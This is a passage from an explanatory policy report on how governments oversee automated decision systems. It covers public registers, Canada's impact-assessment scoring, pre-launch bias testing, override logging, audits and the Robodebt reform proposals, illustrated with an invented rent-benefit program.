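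Even a favourable burden of proof does little for a tenant who loses her home before the hearing. In Idaho, the court stopped the state from cutting participants' budgets until it had sent them adequate notices. A similar rule for benefits would keep payments at their old level while a claimant disputes a cut. The agency would sometimes overpay people who lose their appeals, and it might never recover the money. But it would also have a reason to hear appeals quickly, which it lacks when cuts take effect before the appeal is decided.

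## Which kinds of oversight work?

An appeal can correct an error only after someone notices it and complains. Governments have tried to find faulty systems sooner by listing the software they use, scoring its risks, testing it on real cases and letting outsiders inspect it. Researchers have mostly checked whether agencies did the required paperwork. Few have measured whether decisions improved, so the best evidence of any effect comes from individual systems.

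### Public registers

A public register lists the systems that public bodies use, usually with the purpose, data and supplier of each. A tenant in the invented rent scheme could look up the program before she received a letter, and a journalist could see which other offices had hired the same contractor.

Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025, with 409 systems from 42 organisations. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed every entry. About 86 per cent of the systems are for government employees, not the public. The entries mostly describe what a system can do and how much time it saves. They rarely explain how staff learn to interpret its outputs, and many mention no risk of error. About a quarter do not specify the system's data.

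One entry covers Fuzzy Search/SSAName3, which the border agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system on the register, and produces ranked matches. A reader can't tell from the entry whether a flag obliges an officer to stop a traveller or is only advisory. If officers must act on flags, the software has effective authority over who gets stopped.

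The entries that do mention the final decision attribute it to a person. The rent office would probably write that its program "assists" clerks, because its managers believe this. The register would then contain the same mistake as the decision letter.

Das and colleagues also could not find Chinook, the tool that summarises visa files, though they allow that it may appear under another name. Another possible reason is that the register covers AI and Chinook is a spreadsheet tool. If so, the contractor's rent formula would be missing too. The study examined descriptions of the systems, not the systems in use, so an agency may train its staff well without having mentioned it.

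The Dutch and British registers collect more useful information. The Dutch one, which opened in December 2022, also accepts simple rule-based programs and has fields for the legal basis and the human role. Britain's covers how a tool fits into a decision and how staff review its results. But agencies have been slow to fill them in. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government, many of them experiments, and found only 5 per cent of them in the register, which was then voluntary. Britain made its register compulsory for large departments in 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that it held only 33 records in January 2025.

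Registers would show more about who makes decisions if each entry gave the number of outputs in the past year, the number that officials overrode, and the number of errors in a checked sample. If an agency couldn't supply those figures, the blank spaces would at least make that visible.

### Scoring the risks in Canada

In an impact assessment, an agency considers possible harm before it starts using a system. The questionnaire for Canada's directive on automated decisions assigns points to answers about risk. The total, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels applies.

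| Level | Share of maximum | Who may decide | Examples of other duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | The system alone | A general explanation of common results |
| II | 26–50% | The system alone | Notice to applicants, review by an expert, reasons for refusals |
| III | 51–75% | A human makes the final decision | Training for staff, approval by the head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | A human makes the final decision | Review by two experts, approval by the Treasury Board |

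Suppose the maximum is 200 points and the department gives the rent program 96. That is 48 per cent, or Level II, so the program could issue awards without a clerk. An official then points out that a family that loses its flat may not find another. The department changes its answers about how long the effects last, which adds eight points. The total of 104 is 52 per cent, or Level III, so a human must now make the final decision.

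The department also earns points for precautions, such as consulting experts and checking its data. If it gets at least 80 per cent of those points, it deducts 15 per cent from its risk score. The result is 0.85 × 104 = 88.4, or 44 per cent, and the program is back on Level II. Any system that scores between 51 and 58 per cent can drop a level this way.

The deduction makes sense because precautions reduce risk and departments need a reason to take them. But the scoring lets one precaution substitute for another. Consulting a privacy expert can help remove the requirement that a person decide the award for the family of a boy in a wheelchair, even though the consultation does nothing for the boy.

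The assessment also relies on the department's view of who decides. A system that only supports an official scores lower than one that replaces her, and the department says which kind it has before anyone has used it. At Level III, a clerk who signs every amount formally satisfies the rule that a human must decide. Departments must review their assessments periodically, so they could replace the original guess with a year of records showing what clerks did.

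Compliance is hard to judge from outside. Das and colleagues cite a study that found published government assessments for only 4 per cent of 303 automated tools, or about 12. Some of the rest needed no assessment, because the directive covers only administrative decisions and originally exempted older systems. But a citizen who finds no assessment can't tell whether the tool was exempt or the department failed to do one. In Britain, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed compulsory assessments in the UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*.

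Publishing assessments has one clear benefit. Because Canada published the assessment of its visitor visa model, researchers could compare the official answers with what applicants experienced.

### Testing before launch

Comparing a system's outputs with correct answers can show that an agency is wrong about its system. In 2025, Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* described how Amsterdam had built and tested Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. Early tests showed that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. The developers reweighted the training data to remove the difference, then tried the model on new applications in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It also did no better than the caseworkers. The city abandoned the model because of these results.

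A correction that worked on old cases failed on new ones, so a test on past data alone would have wrongly suggested that it worked. Amsterdam could also stop using the system easily, because its caseworkers were still doing the job. An agency that has already dismissed its caseworkers has a much stronger reason to accept a poor result.

An overall error rate can hide a serious problem for a small group. Suppose 10 per cent of the rent applicants have a disabled family member, and the program gets 22 per cent of their awards wrong, against 2 per cent of everyone else's. The overall rate is 0.1 × 22 + 0.9 × 2 = 4 per cent, which may look acceptable. A random sample of 500 cases would include about 11 errors among 50 cases from the smaller group and nine errors among 450 from the larger one, which is enough to reveal the pattern. If a group makes up only 1 per cent of applicants, the same sample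 would include about five of its cases, so the tester should deliberately add more.

The tester also has to know who belongs to each group. The rent form has no field for disability, so she could not calculate the error rate for people with disabilities from the program's own records and would have to ask the households.

A test may also reveal a problem without leading to any change. In February 2024 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions analysed a model that selects possibly fraudulent claims for advance payments of Universal Credit, and found statistically significant disparities between groups. *The Guardian* reported the analysis that December, after the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained it. The department said that it had no immediate concerns about discrimination and that a human always made the final decision. That safeguard works only if the reviewers correct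 the disparity. Even if they do, a claimant who was wrongly selected may have waited longer for her money during the investigation.

### Monitoring a system in use

Once a system is running, the easiest way to get information about it is to log each override with the official's reason. If clerks in six offices override the rent program because of a wheelchair, a manager who reads the log will soon discover that the program has no field for wheelchair use. An empty log is much less informative, because clerks may disagree with the program without overriding it.

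The agency should also record when staff change an entry after seeing the output. Otherwise the log will show the new output as one that the official accepted. A cluster of these changes, especially ones that just cross a threshold, would suggest that officials are correcting the software's output by changing entries instead of openly overriding it.

The agency can test whether the output influences the clerks by having experienced officials decide some cases again. Suppose it draws 800 of the forty thousand rent applications at random each year, and the officials have half an hour for each and telephone the household. They see the program's amount for only half the applications. If they depart from that amount in 4 per cent of the 400 cases where they see it and 10 per cent of the 400 where they don't, seeing the output probably explains the gap of six points, since the officials otherwise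 had the same time and information. The margin of error on the gap is about three and a half points.

The exercise would take 400 hours, about two and a half months of one official's time. A panel could then examine the roughly 56 cases where the official and the program disagreed, since the exercise alone would not show which awards were right. If the ordinary clerks, who have only a few minutes per case, almost never depart from the program, the agency would also learn how much their workload matters.

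None of this helps the tenant unless somebody can act on the results. An official with the power to suspend the system needs to set a threshold in advance, such as an error rate above 5 per cent for any large group. Otherwise people under pressure to keep the program running will decide whether each bad result is bad enough to justify suspending it. She also needs a fallback, because switching off a benefits program may leave everyone unpaid. One option is to keep paying existing claimants their last correct amount and let the program approve new claims but not refuse them.

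### American agencies and high-impact AI

American federal agencies must take most of these measures. Under the White House budget office's memorandum of April 2025, an agency must test a high-impact AI system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system. An agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement, but the agency must report waivers to the budget office and publish a summary.

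Agencies' record on earlier and easier duties was poor. In 2022 Ho and two Stanford colleagues looked for public evidence that the government had carried out AI requirements from two executive orders and a statute. They could verify fewer than 40 per cent of the requirements, and about half of the agencies they examined had not published the required inventory of AI uses. Some agencies may have complied without publishing evidence. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress and had better access, reported in December 2023 that 15 of 20 agencies' inventories contained incomplete or inaccurate data.

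Reporting has since grown, and the 2026 inventory that Caputo cites suggests that agencies now take this duty more seriously. But the inventory shows only which uses agencies listed and how they classed them, not how many of the 445 high-impact uses had passed a test by the April 2026 deadline or how many of the others should have been classed as high-impact.

### Auditors and ombudsmen

An outside body can check an agency's account if it has access to the underlying records. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that only three met all its basic requirements. Nine systems are too few to estimate a national rate, but each finding is based on an inspection. In a wider count of AI systems in 2024, the auditors found that organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of them.

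Audits can fail when the auditor has to trust what officials tell her. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017, officials misled the investigators about the legal advice. The Ombudsman's report covered fairness, accuracy and administration, but not whether the scheme was lawful. iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill* describes a later proposal to let the Ombudsman's staff examine agency records remotely, for example with a user account and password. Australian law now includes such a power. An investigator with this access could compare the rent program's amounts with the awards in the letters before interviewing anyone.

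The Ombudsman could still only recommend a change. When she called for a wider override power in home care, the department merely "noted" it. A body that can order an agency to suspend a system would have more effect, but it would also have to answer for the people who went unpaid as a result.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators in Britain handle some of the harms from AI, but no single body co-ordinates them. A claimant harmed by a fraud score might reasonably complain to the data protection regulator, the equality regulator or an ombudsman, and each might see only part of what went wrong.

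### Two recommendations from the Robodebt Royal Commission

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider "a consistent legal framework in which automation in government services can operate" (Recommendation 17.1, quoted in Kate Chaney MP's *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat*, 2026). Under this framework, people would have a clear way to have decisions reviewed, departments would explain on their websites how they used automation, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The Commission also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their technical workings and their fairness (Recommendation 17.2).

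The government accepted both in 2023. Chaney, an independent MP, told Parliament in September 2026 that it had implemented neither, according to The Medical Republic. The Attorney-General's Department published options for reform in November 2024 and consulted on them into early 2025. In July 2026, three years after the Royal Commission had asked for rules, the government announced that it would develop a framework, led by the Attorney-General, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. In September a spokesperson said that the department was still consulting to make sure that the framework was "appropriate, effective, and durable".

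Each new statute can have its own review arrangements. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026) tells agencies to ask the Attorney-General's Department about current requirements, and to consider whether someone can get merits review of a decision that an official has substituted for the computer's. The answer could differ from one benefit to the next. In June, UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, criticised a disability bill that replaced routine internal review of automated decisions with a power for the agency's chief executive to intervene. It noted that officials use a similar power in visa cases only in highly exceptional circumstances.

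Chaney introduced an alternative, the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill, on 7 September 2026. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary on a legislation-tracking site, sets out its main provisions. The bill would apply to significant automated action by federal bodies but would give them no new power to automate. With some exceptions, it would forbid them to automate discretionary judgements. They would have to assess the risks first, tell people about an automated decision and explain it. High-risk systems would need a human override, and existing routes to review would remain.

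The bill would also create a public register and let the Ombudsman review and audit systems. Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) cites a finding that at least 23 agencies used automated decisions but only four said so on their websites. Australia's new privacy rules will require more disclosure, but won't bring it together in one list.

The override requirement would matter most in home care. It would do less for the rent scheme, where clerks can already override the program but never do. An audit would be more likely to reveal this, but it might not happen if the office described its program as advice and nobody outside questioned that description.

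One disagreement is over how uniform the rules should be. In the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated decision making summary of public consultation process*, 55 per cent of respondents wanted agencies to be able to adapt the rules, and 35 per cent wanted the same rules everywhere. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) reports that nearly 80 per cent of the people she surveyed wanted mandatory rules in legislation. Neither group represents the whole country. The two results are compatible, because Parliament could make testing, notice and outside audit compulsory while letting each agency choose, say, how often to test. The government is unlikely to support Chaney's bill.

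### What oversight costs

Each new requirement may be reasonable, but together they can slow an agency down without improving its decisions. Caputo gives the example of an American limit on fine particles in the air. The government took three years to change one number, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble to the rule, although the law requires only a "concise" explanation. Agencies write defensively because opponents will search the documents for a mistake. An agency that expects a lawsuit over its impact assessment may likewise spend more effort on the wording than on the program.

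Caputo proposes that courts give more weight to decisions from systems that the agency has audited against set standards of accuracy, quality and fairness. The added weight would give agencies a reason to test their systems. One audit can cover thousands of decisions, so the cost would grow more slowly than the number of cases. But if agencies could choose a lenient auditor, a poor audit would make bad decisions harder to challenge.

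Delaying a program to assess it also harms people. Suppose a program could pay 10,000 claims a month immediately instead of after three weeks, and an assessment takes six months. Sixty thousand households then wait three weeks longer than necessary. But if the program wrongly refuses 4 per cent of claims, the assessment prevents up to 2,400 wrongful refusals in that time. The agency can avoid much of both harms by running the program from the start but using it only to approve claims. It could pay approved claims at once, after a brief fraud check, and have officials decide the rest as before, without seeing the program's refusals. Comparing their decisions with the program's would provide much of the evidence needed for the assessment.

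Agencies can also escape the rules by describing a system as a pilot, a spreadsheet or a support tool. In the Canadian register, 44 per cent of systems were labelled "in development", and there is no evidence that departments chose that label to avoid scrutiny. But an honest manager could easily choose a category with lighter requirements, because it matches what she believes and saves her work. Green's warning that a nominal human check gives false reassurance applies here too, since having a reviewer often puts a system in the lighter category.

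### Whose account of the decision?

The measures differ in how far they depend on what the agency says about its own officials.

| Measure | Source of the claim about who decides | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Public register | The agency's entry | Published override and error figures |
| Impact assessment | The agency's answers, often before launch | A later review of what officials did |
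| Error rates by group | None needed | Not applicable, because it measures results |
| Override log | Records that officials create | Late changes to entries, and time spent per case |
| Cases decided afresh | The comparison itself | A repeat by officials from another office |
| Outside audit | The auditor, if she has the records | The agency's reply and its own tests |

The first two are the most common, probably because they are cheap and an agency can complete them without learning anything unwelcome. They still help an auditor decide where to look. But she should not use them to decide which systems to skip, because a system with unacknowledged authority is likely to appear in them as a support tool, if it appears at all.

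She could begin instead with payments and refusals, and ask what software processed each case before the official saw it. In the rent office, she would need the program's amount, the amount in the letter and how long the clerk had the file open. The office could provide these figures without conceding that the program decides anything. If the amounts always matched and most files were open for less than a minute, she would have good reason to order new decisions on a sample of cases and to phone those tenants herself.
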